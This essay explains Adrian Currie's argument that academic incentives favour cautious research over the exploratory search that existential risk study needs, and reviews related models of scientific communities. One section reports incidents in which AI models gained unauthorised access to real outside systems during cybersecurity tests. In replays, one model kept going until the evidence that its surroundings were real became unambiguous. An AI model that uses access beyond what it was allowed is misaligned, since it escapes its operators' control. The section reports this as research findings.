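# Adrian Currie on creativity and well-adapted science in existential risk research

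## Currie's question and his definition of scientific creativity

Adrian Currie is a philosopher of science at the University of Exeter. In his 2019 paper *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, he asks whether academic rewards suit the study of catastrophes that have never happened. Universities, journals and funders reward researchers for publications, citations and successful grant proposals. Someone who studies human extinction has no past case to measure and often no settled discipline to work in. Currie thinks that such a person must look widely for ideas and evidence, and that academic careers discourage this. His question belongs to the social epistemology of science, which studies how the organisation of scientific communities affects what they come to know.

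Currie came to the question through his work on sciences that study the past. His book *Rock, Bone and Ruin* (2018) deals with palaeontology, geology and archaeology, whose practitioners work from a patchy record and cannot rerun the past. He told CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, that they make progress anyway because they "adopt surprising, creative strategies". He was then working at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and in the same interview he worried that a science of existential risk would need to be creative and speculative, but that scientists have little incentive to be either.

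Currie spent two years at the Cambridge centre, funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. While there he edited a 2018 special issue of the journal *Futures* on existential and catastrophic risk, which he told CRASSH was among the work he was proudest of. The 2019 paper appeared in a second special issue he edited, in *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science*, and Open Book Publishers reprinted it in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). The six papers in the second special issue address what Currie calls "promotion questions" in *Creativity, conservativeness & the social epistemology of science* (2018). These are questions about which features shape a scientific community and which of them one could change to get more of the knowledge one wants.

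### What counts as an existential risk

Most writers in existential risk studies, a field that has formed since about 2000, use "existential risk" to mean a threat of human extinction or of the permanent loss of what civilisation could become. They usually draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition, as Currie quotes it, covers any risk that could bring "Earth-originating intelligent life" to an early end or destroy most of its chances of developing in a desirable way.

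Currie defines existential risk more loosely, and he calls his definition idiosyncratic. He counts any threat to a thing's existence as an existential risk to that thing. A person takes one when crossing the road, and the human species takes one when it amasses nuclear weapons. He measures catastrophic risks on a scale, such as lives lost or money spent. By these definitions, an earthquake that kills a million people is a catastrophe but not an existential risk to the species, while a village under a failing dam faces an existential risk. Currie sees no need for one orthodox definition, so long as people are clear in a given discussion.

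The difference matters little to his argument, because Currie, like Bostrom, deals with the upper end of the range, which is human extinction or the loss of crucial aspects of civilisation. He is most concerned with emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence and synthetic biology. He says the typical cases are more or less unprecedented, large, complex and improbable. The definitions do still differ in that Bostrom's includes a value judgement, that the future development has to be desirable, which Currie's lacks.

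### Scientists as credit seekers

Currie borrows from what he calls the "economic" approach to science, a loose label for models that treat scientists as people who respond to incentives. The scientists in these models want credit in the form of publications, citations, posts and prizes. Wanting credit need not lead to bad science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) recounts an argument for this by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. If every scientist cared only about the truth and judged the evidence in the same way, they might all choose the most promising line of research and neglect the others. A desire for credit could lead some of them to work on something else, since a crowded project leaves less credit for each scientist.

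A trade-off between exploration and exploitation underlies this. A scientist can exploit what already seems to work or explore alternatives that will probably fail but might turn out better, and time spent on one can't be spent on the other.

The simplest model of the choice is a two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". Each arm stands for a theory, a method or a medical treatment, and succeeds with a fixed probability that the scientists do not know. A scientist pulls whichever arm currently looks better, sees the result and revises her estimate. If the better arm fails on its first few trials, she drops it. Because she learns only about the arm she pulls, her own work cannot then correct the mistake.

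Kevin Zollman simulated networks of many such scientists, where each also learns from her neighbours' results. Densely connected communities settled on the wrong arm more often, because early unlucky results reached everyone at once and they all gave up on the better arm. In sparser networks, some members missed the discouraging results and kept pulling the better arm, so those communities were slower but more often right.

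According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later work found the effect only for hard problems, with few scientists, small batches of evidence and arms that differ little in quality. A fully connected community even does better than a sparse one if its members occasionally learn something about the arm they do not favour. Zollman's more general point still holds, which is that a community has to keep several options open for a while before it agrees on one.

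A two-armed bandit model gives scientists only two options. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) gave their simulated scientists a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is one approach to a research topic: a question, a set of instruments, a way of analysing the data and a background theory. A square's height represents the significance of what its approach would reveal. Two hills rise from a flat plain, and the scientists start on the plain without knowing where the hills are.

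"Followers" check the eight squares around them and move to higher ground that somebody has already visited. "Mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has visited. "Controls" climb and ignore everyone else. In 100 runs, groups of ten followers never found both summits. Ten controls found both in 95 of 100 runs, but took a median of 2,553 steps. Ten mavericks nearly always found both, in an average of 80 steps.

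A population of 400 followers visited 17% of the squares that had any significance, and adding ten mavericks raised the figure to 28%. Part of the increase came from stuck followers who reached new squares by following the mavericks' trails. The model leaves out the cost of research, and Weisberg and Muldoon suspected that the mavericks' approach is more expensive in real life. They therefore favoured having a few mavericks among many followers, but declined to give a number.

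These numbers need some caution. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, found errors in the work and argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mixed communities still tend to do better in adjusted versions of the model, though in one version the advantage appears only on rugged landscapes with many peaks. The models make it plausible that the right amount of exploration depends on the shape of the problem, which is the point Currie uses, but they do not establish that science needs more mavericks.

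### Hot and cold search

Currie needs a definition of creativity that applies to communities as well as to people, so that he can say whether a community explores enough. He starts from a psychology experiment on children, reported by Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017) in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*. The experiment used a machine that lights up when certain blocks, called "blickets", sit on top of it. Adults normally assume that each block either works by itself or doesn't work. In the crucial condition, people first watched trials in which the machine needed two blickets together. They then saw new blocks in an ambiguous trial that fitted either rule, and had to say which blocks were blickets.

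For the critical block, 92% of four-year-olds gave the answer that fits the unusual two-block rule, compared with 56% to 60% of children between six and eleven, 28% of young adolescents and 25% of adults. The older participants had seen the same evidence but went back to the rule they had assumed before the experiment.

Gopnik and colleagues describe the difference in terms borrowed from computing. A low-temperature search makes small adjustments to the current hypothesis. It quickly finds a good enough answer but may miss a better one that is very different. A high-temperature search moves to very different hypotheses on slight evidence, which wastes effort on unlikely ideas but sometimes turns up something new. Programmers often start with a high-temperature search and gradually lower the temperature, a technique called simulated annealing. The psychologists suggest that human childhood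 is evolution's version of this technique.

Currie applies this to science by distinguishing "cold" from "hot" searches. The possible answers to a research problem form a "solution space", and the researcher's priors, meaning how likely she thinks each idea is before testing it, determine which answers are near each other and which are far apart. A cold search works methodically through answers close to what she already expects, while a hot search jumps to more distant ones.

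Currie's example is the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Nearly everyone says that 9 comes next, but other rules also fit. The sequence could be 1 followed by the odd primes, which gives 11, or the decimal digits of 359/2645, which gives 2. Answering 9 is an example of cold search. A hot searcher puts less weight on her priors and will try an idea that looks unpromising, perhaps even one that has failed before.

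Currie defines a researcher's creativity as "proportional to the likelihood of that agent attempting a distant solution", with distance measured by the researcher's own priors. Researchers who exhaust nearby solutions first are conservative, in a non-political sense.

Currie takes more vocabulary than evidence from the experiment. The four-year-olds had just watched the two-block rule at work and did well by believing what they saw, whereas Currie's hot searcher tries odd ideas before there is much support for them. Measuring distance by priors also creates a problem. Gopnik and colleagues point out that a child may search broadly because her priors are flat, meaning that she finds many hypotheses about equally likely. For someone with perfectly flat priors, no solution is more distant than any other, so on Currie's wording she could not count as creative however widely she searched. Currie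 does not draw this consequence, but it does little harm to his purpose, since trained scientists have strong expectations to depart from.

Currie says that when nobody knows whether the good answers are near or far, staying put may be just as risky as hot search. But hot search usually takes more resources, and a researcher who is already near a good answer does badly to jump away from it.

### How cautious people can make a creative group

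Currie defines creativity separately for groups. A community is more creative the more likely its members, taken together, are to explore a wide solution space. A community's creativity can differ from that of its individual members, as an invented example (not Currie's) shows.

Ten cautious researchers might each examine only five adjacent answers in a row of 100 possible ones. If all ten trained in the same department and start at the same place, they examine the same five answers, and the group covers 5 of the 100. If they start ten places apart, the group covers 50, even though each researcher is just as cautious as before.

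Ten bold researchers who each pick five places at random, without consulting one another, will sometimes pick the same place, so on average they cover about 40. In this toy problem, the well-spread cautious group covers more places than the bold one.

Currie mentions several ways this can happen. Researchers may start with widely different priors or search by different methods. They may also not see all of one another's results, as in Zollman's sparse networks. Weisberg and Muldoon's mavericks are another case, because each moves only one square at a time, yet a population of them covers a lot of ground. Conversely, a group of hot searchers that keeps no record of what it has tried may make large jumps for years without accumulating anything.

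Currie also distinguishes creative search from exhaustive search. Given enough time, the ten researchers who share a starting point could work outwards until they had examined all 100 places, and the scattered ten could do the same by filling in the gaps. Both groups would eventually learn the same things, but they would know very different things until then, so the order of the search matters a good deal when a problem has a deadline.

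Currie's real example comes from palaeontology. For more than a century, specialists divided the dinosaurs into the bird-hipped Ornithischia and the lizard-hipped Saurischia, two groups thought to have diverged in the Triassic. This division determined where newly found early fossils could belong and shaped questions about how dinosaurs evolved and spread. In 2017 Matthew Baron and two colleagues reanalysed a wide set of anatomical characters and produced a family tree with a quite different basic split. Max Langer and colleagues responded with an analysis that recovered the old tree, but only weakly. Baron's group replied that this result was statistically indistinguishable from one favouring the new tree.

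Currie does not say who is right. He thinks the base of the dinosaur tree is now "up for grabs", which makes the field hotter. Hypotheses that palaeontologists would once have ruled out from the start are now worth pursuing, because both individual expectations and the norms of the field have loosened. The case illustrates his definition well, but it is weaker evidence that creativity benefits research, since Currie describes a larger set of options without measuring how researchers used it. A new result loosened the expectations and norms in this case. Currie's larger claim is that a change in the social structure of science could do the same, and he goes on to blame that structure for much of the conservatism he sees.

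### What the definition leaves out

Currie does not claim to capture everything people mean by creativity. He says his definition does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. A researcher who chose remote ideas by rolling dice, for example, would score highly. He suggests that attention to how people revise their priors after each attempt might help, but he does not develop the idea. Mike Schneider later questioned how far the account applies in *Creativity in the social epistemology of science* (2020).

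Currie's definition of creativity also excludes ingenuity. Some people have well-trained hunches about which trick will work in an outlandish situation, and what they try may be close to their own priors even when it astonishes everyone else. It leaves out inventive work within a cold search too, such as an elegant experiment on a familiar question. Currie accepts these exclusions because he wants the term to pick out only the kind of search that he thinks existential risk demands and academic science does little to encourage.

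## Why Currie thinks academic incentives suit existential risk badly

Currie's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Academic incentives promote cold search, in which researchers stay close to what they already expect.
2. The study of existential risk calls for hot search, in which researchers try distant ideas.
3. So academic science is badly adapted to studying existential risk.

Currie says that cold search might be the best strategy for most of science, so he does not think conservatism is bad in general. The first premise is a criticism only if some subject needs the opposite strategy. He also assumes that research on existential risk is worth doing, because even a little knowledge that might make extinction less likely would be valuable.

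Currie argues informally for the first premise, describing how academic science works and inferring what sort of research it encourages. He allows for exceptions, "some rather glaring", and wonders whether awards like the Nobel Prizes push scientists towards riskier work.

### How science became more cautious

Currie starts from a historical argument by the philosopher Kyle Stanford. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), Stanford argues that three changes since the early nineteenth century have left scientists with less incentive and freedom to challenge accepted theories.

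Science became a profession in the middle decades of that century. Until then, most people who studied nature lived on private wealth, patronage or another job. Charles Darwin was a gentleman amateur and Gregor Mendel was a monk. Patrons sometimes imposed restrictions, but few knew enough to dictate methods or theories, and different patrons wanted different things. A professional scientist's income depended on what her colleagues thought of her research. Since the same colleagues judged everyone in the field, they pushed everyone in roughly the same direction.

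Professionals could still choose how to work, and their peers judged the results. After the Second World War, governments began to pay for academic science through grants for particular projects, so a panel of experts in the current theory had to agree that a project deserved the money before the work began. In one experiment that Stanford cites, reviewers rated made-up studies of conventional treatments above made-up studies of unorthodox ones, although the evidence was equally strong. Applicants also adjust their proposals in advance. In a survey of people who had applied to the US National Science Foundation, two-thirds agreed that it was unlikely to fund high-risk exploratory research. Applicants who believe this have good reason to leave out their strangest ideas. Currie adds that a small number of central funders, which want explicit goals from the start, will tend to favour large,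 safe projects.

The third change is the growth of "big science", meaning research by large teams with expensive equipment. Young scientists in such teams spend years on the lab head's research programme. At the US National Institutes of Health, the median age at which researchers with a PhD won their first major grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. People under 40 received more than half of its competitive research awards in 1980 and less than 17% in 2003. Heads of large labs also have reason to be cautious, because a failed project could damage their staff's careers as well as their own.

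The figures on funded scientists' ages are evidence of lost creativity only if younger scientists have more radical ideas, as the historian of science Thomas Kuhn believed. Much of Stanford's other evidence is testimony. He concedes that people who fail to get grants may well blame the system's conservatism, so he gives particular weight to complaints from those who ran it. Raynard Kington, then acting director of the National Institutes of Health, said the system "probably provides disincentives to funding really transformative research".

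Stanford also finds it hard to weigh these pressures against the growing diversity of scientists. That diversity matters for Currie because people with different starting points can make a community creative even if each of them is cautious. But Currie has less to prove than Stanford. He has to show only that present incentives favour cold search, not that Darwin's contemporaries were bolder.

### Jobs, journals, disciplines and reputations

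Currie adds several pressures of his own, beginning with the shortage of academic jobs. Nature's *Many Junior Scientists Need to Take a Hard Look at Their Job Prospects* (2017) reports a survey of more than 5,700 doctoral students, three-quarters of whom thought they would probably pursue an academic career. Currie quotes the editorial's statement that only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post. With so few posts available, a student is safer choosing a topic that established researchers already respect, since a hot search may leave her with nothing to publish.

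Well-known scientists also get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. An odd idea from a new or obscure lab may therefore go unnoticed even if it is good.

Kitcher's argument about crowded projects suggests that scarce jobs need not make people cautious. Currie himself says one formal model should make us hesitate before assuming that more competition produces more conservatism.

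Publishing standards also narrow the search. Many fields expect a result to pass a threshold of statistical significance, and journals often reject studies that find no effect. Some research therefore never appears, and scientists learn to choose questions likely to give a publishable answer. Hot searchers also need a community record of past attempts, and unpublished failures are missing from it, though Currie does not make this connection himself.

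Disciplines confine researchers to familiar questions and techniques. A field's most prestigious journals mostly publish work on its core subjects, so research that crosses fields tends to appear in less prestigious places and counts for less in job and grant applications. Departments also prefer people who work on the core of their discipline. Training has a similar effect because students absorb unspoken expectations about which questions are interesting and which answers are legitimate. Currie accepts that shared training makes scientists more productive by helping them understand one another, but he thinks it also makes radical ideas harder to have.

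Another problem is what the philosopher Huw Price calls a "reputation trap". His example is cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons said they had evidence that nuclear fusion could happen near room temperature, inside palladium that had absorbed deuterium, a form of hydrogen. In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2025) recount that many groups tried to reproduce the result and most failed. Within months the claims seemed false and had also become disreputable. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) argues that the subject has been stuck ever since, because scientists outside the trap won't look at new evidence for fear of damaging their reputations, and nobody listens to the scientists inside it.

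Price connects this to existential risk. He co-founded the Cambridge centre where Currie later worked, and he recalls telling the astronomer Martin Rees, another founder, that some of the issues they wanted to study seemed "a bit flakey". They decided to use Cambridge's reputation to make such subjects more respectable. Price worries that even if science eventually sorts good fringe ideas from bad ones, it could do so too late when one of those ideas is a correct warning of catastrophe.

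Cold fusion illustrates how a subject can become too disreputable for scientists to work on, but it does not show that the world lost anything as a result. That would require the dismissed idea to be right, and Price grants that far more fringe proposals have failed than succeeded. Currie has a related concern that scientists who warn of danger in their own field put their careers at risk, because researchers and money may quickly leave a technology that begins to look illegitimate.

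Currie lists ten sources of conservatism in all. One, drawn from modelling work, is that the habits behind successful cold searches will spread if they pass more easily from one lab to the next. He calls the list speculative and "surely incomplete". Most of the entries are plausible, but he does not estimate how much each contributes, so a reformer cannot use the list to decide where to start.

### Four obstacles to studying existential risk

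Currie bases the second premise on a description of the field's "epistemic situation", meaning its obstacles to knowledge and its resources for overcoming them. He picks out four features, but does not think that every existential risk has all of them or that other fields have none.

**Uniqueness.** Scientists usually build theories from several examples of what they want to explain. Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions have left geological traces, so researchers can estimate their frequency and effects. Humans have also survived roughly 100,000 years of natural hazards, which is some reason to expect to survive another century of them. New technologies have no such record, so researchers studying them need methods that work when direct evidence is scarce.

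Currie and Kirsten Walsh call a system "wild" if its parts depend heavily on one another and outside shocks often disturb it. Currie's example is an extreme solar flare. By his account, it would kill the roughly half a million people in the air, knock out every satellite and temporarily remove the ozone layer. How much more harm followed would depend on how trade, transport, health care and politics affected one another. An expert on any one of these could not work this out alone, and nobody can isolate the parts in a laboratory, so researchers need ways of studying the connections as well as the parts.

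Researchers may be unsure how likely a known danger is, and there may be other dangers they haven't thought of at all. Currie points out that the known candidates already range from asteroids to nuclear politics to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. In the landscape models, this means researchers don't know how many hills there are or how far the map extends. They need to explore, ideally with a systematic way of finding dangers that nobody has listed.

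Existential risk research attracts public attention because human extinction makes good material for films and newspapers. A young field will get many things wrong, and politicians might act rashly on a mistaken warning, or stop listening after several. Currie also draws on Jonathan Wiener's idea of a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which people neglect a danger because it is rare. Such events do not come easily to mind, and people can become numb to very large numbers of deaths. Legal penalties also deter people less if the catastrophe would destroy the courts. Researchers therefore have to communicate with care.

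These features support the second premise to different degrees. Uncertainty about which risks exist is the best reason for hot search, because working carefully through familiar dangers may never lead to an unfamiliar one. Uniqueness and wildness are reasons to use many kinds of evidence, which would make a community more creative in Currie's sense if its members spread out. Public attention seems to favor caution instead, because a field that could cause a panic or lose the public's trust has a reason to be careful about strange ideas. Currie himself includes the public eye in his list of things that make science conservative. Researchers could explore widely in private and be cautious in what they announce, but he does not work out how they would combine the two.

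### Lessons from conservation biology and palaeontology

Currie looks for fields that have coped with similar obstacles. One is conservation biology, which the biologist Michael Soulé described in 1985 as a "crisis discipline" and compared to cancer research. Such a field has a practical goal and is open to anyone whose expertise helps to reach it, so conservation biology includes vets and land management experts as well as ecologists. Its members also have to give advice before they are comfortable with the evidence, because a species may die out while they wait.

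Currie thinks the study of existential risk is similar. It aims to prevent catastrophes as well as understand them, and it draws on many disciplines. An added difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which disciplines will matter.

Currie also compares existential risk research with palaeontology, geology and archaeology, the subjects of his earlier work. He credits their success to speculation and a willingness to use many methods. Palaeontologists construct stories about the past that link hypotheses, so that evidence for one bears on the rest. Constructing these stories can also produce new hypotheses to test. Palaeontologists build tools for each particular case and take evidence from wherever they can get it, which is why Currie calls them "methodological omnivores".

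When something has no close parallel, they use partial analogies. To take an invented example, if no living animal resembled an extinct predator as a whole, a palaeontologist might compare its teeth with those of one living animal and its limbs with those of another.

The comparison with palaeontology makes it plausible that speculation can help where evidence is thin. But palaeontologists study events that left traces, so a new fossil can show that a story was wrong. A catastrophe that has never happened has left no traces, and speculation about it may go uncorrected for much longer. Currie says that the two situations are not exactly alike, but he does not discuss this difference.

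There is also a problem with his first premise. Palaeontologists work in universities, apply for grants and publish in journals like other academics, yet Currie describes historical scientists as "highly creative in my sense". If so, ordinary academic incentives do not always prevent hot search. He could answer that palaeontology is one of his exceptions, or that it would be even more creative under better incentives. Either way, someone would need to find out what palaeontologists do differently before concluding that existential risk researchers need a new reward system.

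### Whether AI still fits the description

Artificial intelligence is one of Currie's main examples, and researchers can now study it more directly than his account suggests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

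Anthropic's researchers restarted models from chosen points in the recorded incidents, changed the evidence the models were given, and checked whether they acted differently. One model mostly continued when given clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers can't rerun a solar flare in this way. The company also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. This was a cold search in Currie's sense, and it was useful because the researchers knew what they were looking for.

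Anthropic did not foresee the incidents from its tests before release, because it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The company is also cautious about how far its later simulations apply to the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some faults may appear only in real use, so testing before release is inadequate for finding them. It adds that there is still little evidence on whether AI agents might collude or fail together.

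So uniqueness fits AI less well than it did in 2019, at least for failures that fall far short of catastrophe. Researchers have real cases and can experiment on them, although they still have to guess how much they can learn from these cases about a threat to the species. Wildness fits as well as it did before, and so does uncertainty about which risks exist. AI now seems to need both methodical testing for known faults and a wider search for faults that nobody has thought to test for.

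### Well-adapted and well-ordered science

Currie calls a scientific community "well adapted" to the extent that its incentives promote the research outcomes people want from it, given its epistemic situation. The same incentives could therefore suit one field and not another. Rewards for quick, reliable results might work well when the answer to a problem is probably close to existing work, but badly when researchers don't know where to look.

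Currie warns against confusing how well adapted a field is with how well its scientists adapt to their existing incentives. A young researcher who chooses safe topics, publishes steadily and gets a permanent job has adapted very well. If everyone in her field does the same and nobody looks for unfamiliar dangers, the field is badly adapted. He says scientists will adjust to whatever rewards exist "well enough without our help", so we should examine the rewards.

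He also contrasts well-adapted science with Philip Kitcher's "well-ordered science", whose priorities match those that informed deliberation would choose. Such deliberation weighs people's informed preferences against how efficiently each research programme would serve them and what it would cost. Currie objects that efficiency and cost aren't fixed, because they depend partly on how a society organises its scientists, which it can change.

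Cancer research is a possible example, though not one of Currie's. If an informed public would choose to spend a lot on finding better treatments, and the government does so, then the priorities are well ordered. But Stanford quotes the cancer researcher Susan Love, who complains that institutions reward projects with clear objectives that should quickly lead to publications, and that a wild idea has little chance of funding. He also quotes Richard Klausner, a former director of the US National Cancer Institute, who thinks that important discoveries have mostly come about despite the review system. If they are right, and if better treatments depend on unlikely ideas, then the incentives discourage the research most likely to produce those treatments, even though the funding goes to the right problem.

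A defender of Kitcher could reply that people deliberating with full information would notice the bad incentives and count them as an inefficiency. The two ideas would then differ mainly in emphasis. Even so, Currie's version draws attention to incentives, which a list of research priorities leaves out. It also needs an account like Kitcher's, because "the outcomes people want" does not settle whose wants count.

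### Remedies

Currie mentions a few reforms that funders and journals have begun to try. The National Science Foundation has offered grants for exploratory, "transformative" research. The journal PLOS ONE publishes any result it judges methodologically sound, whether or not the result is exciting. Some funders have tested new ways to allocate money.

Stanford doubts that special grants will help much while panels of experts still choose among proposals, since these experts have the same expectations as before. He would distribute public money in several ways, including prizes for solving particular problems and grants to creative people who choose what to work on. He accepts that more of the research would then fail. PLOS ONE's policy makes unusual results easier to publish, but if Currie is right about careers, a young scientist gains little from it while hiring committees still prefer papers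 in the leading journals of her discipline.

Such reforms are risky, and Currie points out that individual scientists would bear the risk. A scientist who spends three years on a distant idea because a trial scheme encouraged her to could end up without a job. He therefore wants the trials to be fair to participants, for example by providing safety nets.

Currie does not recommend a particular reform. He writes that working out which sources of conservatism one could change, and how, is "above my paygrade", and he describes his list as a first pass at a research agenda. He wants philosophers to use models to suggest possible changes, check them against detailed descriptions of particular fields, and then test the promising ones in practice.

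## Does the argument hold? A cancelled experiment, models of science and Schneider's objection

Currie supports his first premise, that academic incentives promote cold search, mostly with general observations about careers and funding. He gives a detailed case in his 2018 paper *Geoengineering Tensions*, where he describes how a British team gave up a small outdoor experiment on cooling the climate and argues that the episode may have discouraged other scientists from studying the subject.

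### The balloon that never flew

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale. Some proposals would remove carbon dioxide from the air, and others would reflect more sunlight back into space. Scientists understand the basic physics of reflecting sunlight fairly well, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo demonstrated the effect. It put sulphuric acid into the atmosphere and lowered average temperatures by about half a degree for a few years. But the climate is so large and interconnected that simulations and laboratory work can only partly predict what an intervention would do. Currie therefore thinks researchers need field experiments.

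The SPICE project (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) planned a modest experiment in which a tethered balloon with a 1-km hose would spray a small amount of water. A larger version might one day release reflective particles. In September 2011 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, postponed the launch because there had been too little communication with the public and too little discussion of the impacts. More than 50 organisations also signed an open letter demanding an end to the project. They saw the balloon as a symbol of a shift from cutting emissions to treating the symptoms with technology.

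The team cancelled the launch in May 2012, saying that there were too few rules for geoengineering research and that one investigator's patent application for the technology created a possible conflict of interest.

Currie reads the cancellation as a signal to other scientists and their funders. Scientists bet years of work on a research topic, and funders bet money. When a well-funded and respected project can't even spray water from a balloon, both may conclude that the topic is a "bad bet". Geoengineering was already unattractive because it is speculative, needs expensive field tests and crosses disciplines. Currie says the cancellation may partly explain why nobody ran a field experiment on aerosol spraying in the following six years.

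The case shows that a harmless experiment can be cancelled for reasons unrelated to its scientific merit. It makes it plausible that other scientists were deterred but doesn't establish it, because Currie doesn't compare the number of grant applications before and after 2012 or report interviews with scientists who stayed away. The people who stopped the balloon were also mostly not the ones Currie blames in his first premise. A public funder had been willing to support the project, and the trouble came from campaigners, missing rules and a patent rather than from journals or hiring committees.

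Funders also kept supporting some of this research under other names. Currie mentions a £10 million centre, funded in 2015, that studies how crushed rock could absorb carbon dioxide and avoids the word "geoengineering". Later evidence is mixed. A Harvard group announced a similar balloon experiment in 2017 but never flew it, and the university ended the project in 2024. In 2025, however, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments, so if SPICE made the subject look like a bad bet, it did not do so permanently.

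The opponents may also have been right that research would make geoengineering possible, and that governments would then feel less pressure to cut emissions. Currie takes this argument seriously and says that climate scientists are poorly placed to judge it, because it depends on how governments and companies would behave. A topic can therefore be risky for a scientist's career while society has good reason to be wary of it, which makes it harder to say that the incentives are simply wrong.

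Currie suggests that if rules make an important subject less attractive, new forms of credit might make up for it; he does not ask for less oversight. Philosophers have used models to try to determine whether extra credit would work.

### Can science become cautious without anyone choosing caution?

Several of these models appeared in the special issue that Currie edited, and not all of them support him. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) looked for a source of conservatism that does not depend on what individual scientists decide. She treated laboratories as a population under natural selection. Successful labs train students who start their own labs and tend to work the way their supervisors did.

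Her simulation starts with 100 labs, each equally likely to be conservative or risk-taking. Each round, the labs attempt projects and collect credit. Then the oldest lab in a random sample closes, and the lab with the most credit in a second sample produces a new one of the same type. Conservative projects succeed 80% of the time and earn one unit of credit. Successful risky projects earn between 2 and 20 units, depending on the run. Their chance of success varies by lab but is always much lower than 80%, and it is zero for roughly a quarter to a half of risky labs.

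Risky labs could take over even when they earned less credit on average than conservative labs. In one set of runs, the two types won equally often when risky labs could expect 0.5 units of credit per round and conservative labs 0.8. This happens because only the top labs reproduce. Most risky labs do badly, but the few that succeed collect more credit than any conservative lab can.

Fiercer competition therefore helped the risk-takers, because it reserved new labs for the very top performers. This goes against Stanford's suggestion that competition for jobs makes science more conservative. O'Connor warns against reading too much into the result, because young researchers often have to publish quickly to get a job at all, and her model leaves this out. Competition might still make individual scientists choose safer projects while the selection of labs favours risk-taking.

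The results changed when students could not repeat their supervisors' success. In O'Connor's example, an economist's student can build another model of household bargaining, but Einstein's student probably can't produce another theory of relativity. In runs where the students of risk-takers had to draw a new chance of success, conservative labs tended to take over, and although risk-takers still had major successes, these did not lead to lasting lineages.

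Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*, gives an example of how easily one generation of scientists can pass a cautious plan to the next. The evolutionary biologist Brandon Ogbunu recalled that when he was choosing a graduate school in 2003, a prospective adviser told him to pick a virus family, work on it, move on to a related one and then apply for a particular grant. Ogbunu said that the man had "mapped out 10 years of my life".

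O'Connor's model gives Currie one possible cause of conservatism and makes him less confident in another. She presents it as showing how science could become conservative, not how it did. Her "risky" science is also not quite the same as Currie's hot search. She defines risky science by its small chance of earning a lot of credit, whereas he defines hot search by its distance from what the researcher expects. An expensive attempt to confirm something everybody already believes, for example, could be risky without being hot.

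### Would better rewards produce more mavericks?

If credit makes scientists cautious, the obvious remedy is to give more of it for bold work. Heesen, in *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, examines this with a model of one scientist choosing a project. She can aim for a high impact, a good chance of success or a quick result, but more of one means less of at least one of the others. Heesen assumes that credit is proportional to impact, so her expected credit per unit of time is

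impact × probability of success × speed.

He also assumes diminishing returns, so that each further gain in impact, for example, requires a larger sacrifice than the last. He then proves that every scientist has exactly one best choice, which depends on her own trade-off, meaning how much speed and safety she believes she would have to give up for more impact.

In Heesen's example, one scientist does best with a 52% chance of success and an impact of 0.38, while another does best with a 38% chance and an impact of 0.52. Both maximise credit under the same rules, but the second is more of a maverick. Heesen thinks these trade-offs stay fairly stable during a career. The mix of cautious and bold scientists then depends on who happens to be in the field, and there's no particular reason to expect a good mix.

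Heesen's model complicates Currie's first premise, because in it the pursuit of credit leads some scientists to take risks. But the model also supports a weaker version of Currie's worry. Credit may spread scientists sensibly across research problems, as Kitcher argued, but if Heesen is right, we shouldn't count on it to produce the right amount of risk-taking too.

Heesen then makes credit proportional to the square of impact. The more cautious scientist raises her impact from 0.38 to 0.53, and the bolder one goes from 0.52 to 0.64, so both become more ambitious. Two scientists with the same trade-off will always respond in the same way, so extra rewards can shift a whole community but can't turn similar people into a chosen mixture of types.

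That limitation may matter less for existential risk than for science in general. If Currie is right that the field needs more hot search overall, a shift in everyone's behaviour would help, even without an ideal mixture. But Heesen points to an argument by the philosopher Michael Strevens that scientists are best spread across problems when credit is proportional to impact, so correcting one fault could create another. O'Connor also notes that it is hard to tell which projects were high-risk and high-reward. This is harder still for research that aims to prevent a catastrophe, since the sign of success is that nothing happens.

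### Funding by lottery

Both models leave out the funder. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin objects that scientists do not simply choose what to work on, because most proposals never receive funding. He added a central funding body to Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape model, in which height represents a project's significance.

The scientists in Avin's model are all cautious. When a grant ends, they add the significance of the finished project to the field's total and try to move to the highest neighbouring point. They then compete with newcomers for the available grants. Avin compared several ways of choosing whom to fund. One resembles peer review, because it judges a proposal by the known results of similar past projects. Another is a lottery that gives everyone the same chance. The landscape changes as scientists work on it, because a discovery lowers the value of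 repeating the same work and a major one can open up a new area.

On large landscapes, funding with a random element did significantly better than peer review. Reviewers in the model can judge only what resembles earlier work, so they keep funding familiar areas, while a lottery sometimes funds a newcomer far from everyone else. This matters more when the community is small compared with the landscape, which fairly describes existential risk research if Currie is right that nobody knows how far the landscape extends.

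The result also fits Currie's point that cautious people can form a creative group. None of Avin's scientists makes a bold leap, and the wider exploration comes from how the funder chooses among them. But the lottery benefits from the assumption that all the scientists are equally skilled, which means the funder loses nothing by ignoring ability. In real life a lottery would sometimes pass over an excellent researcher for a poor one.

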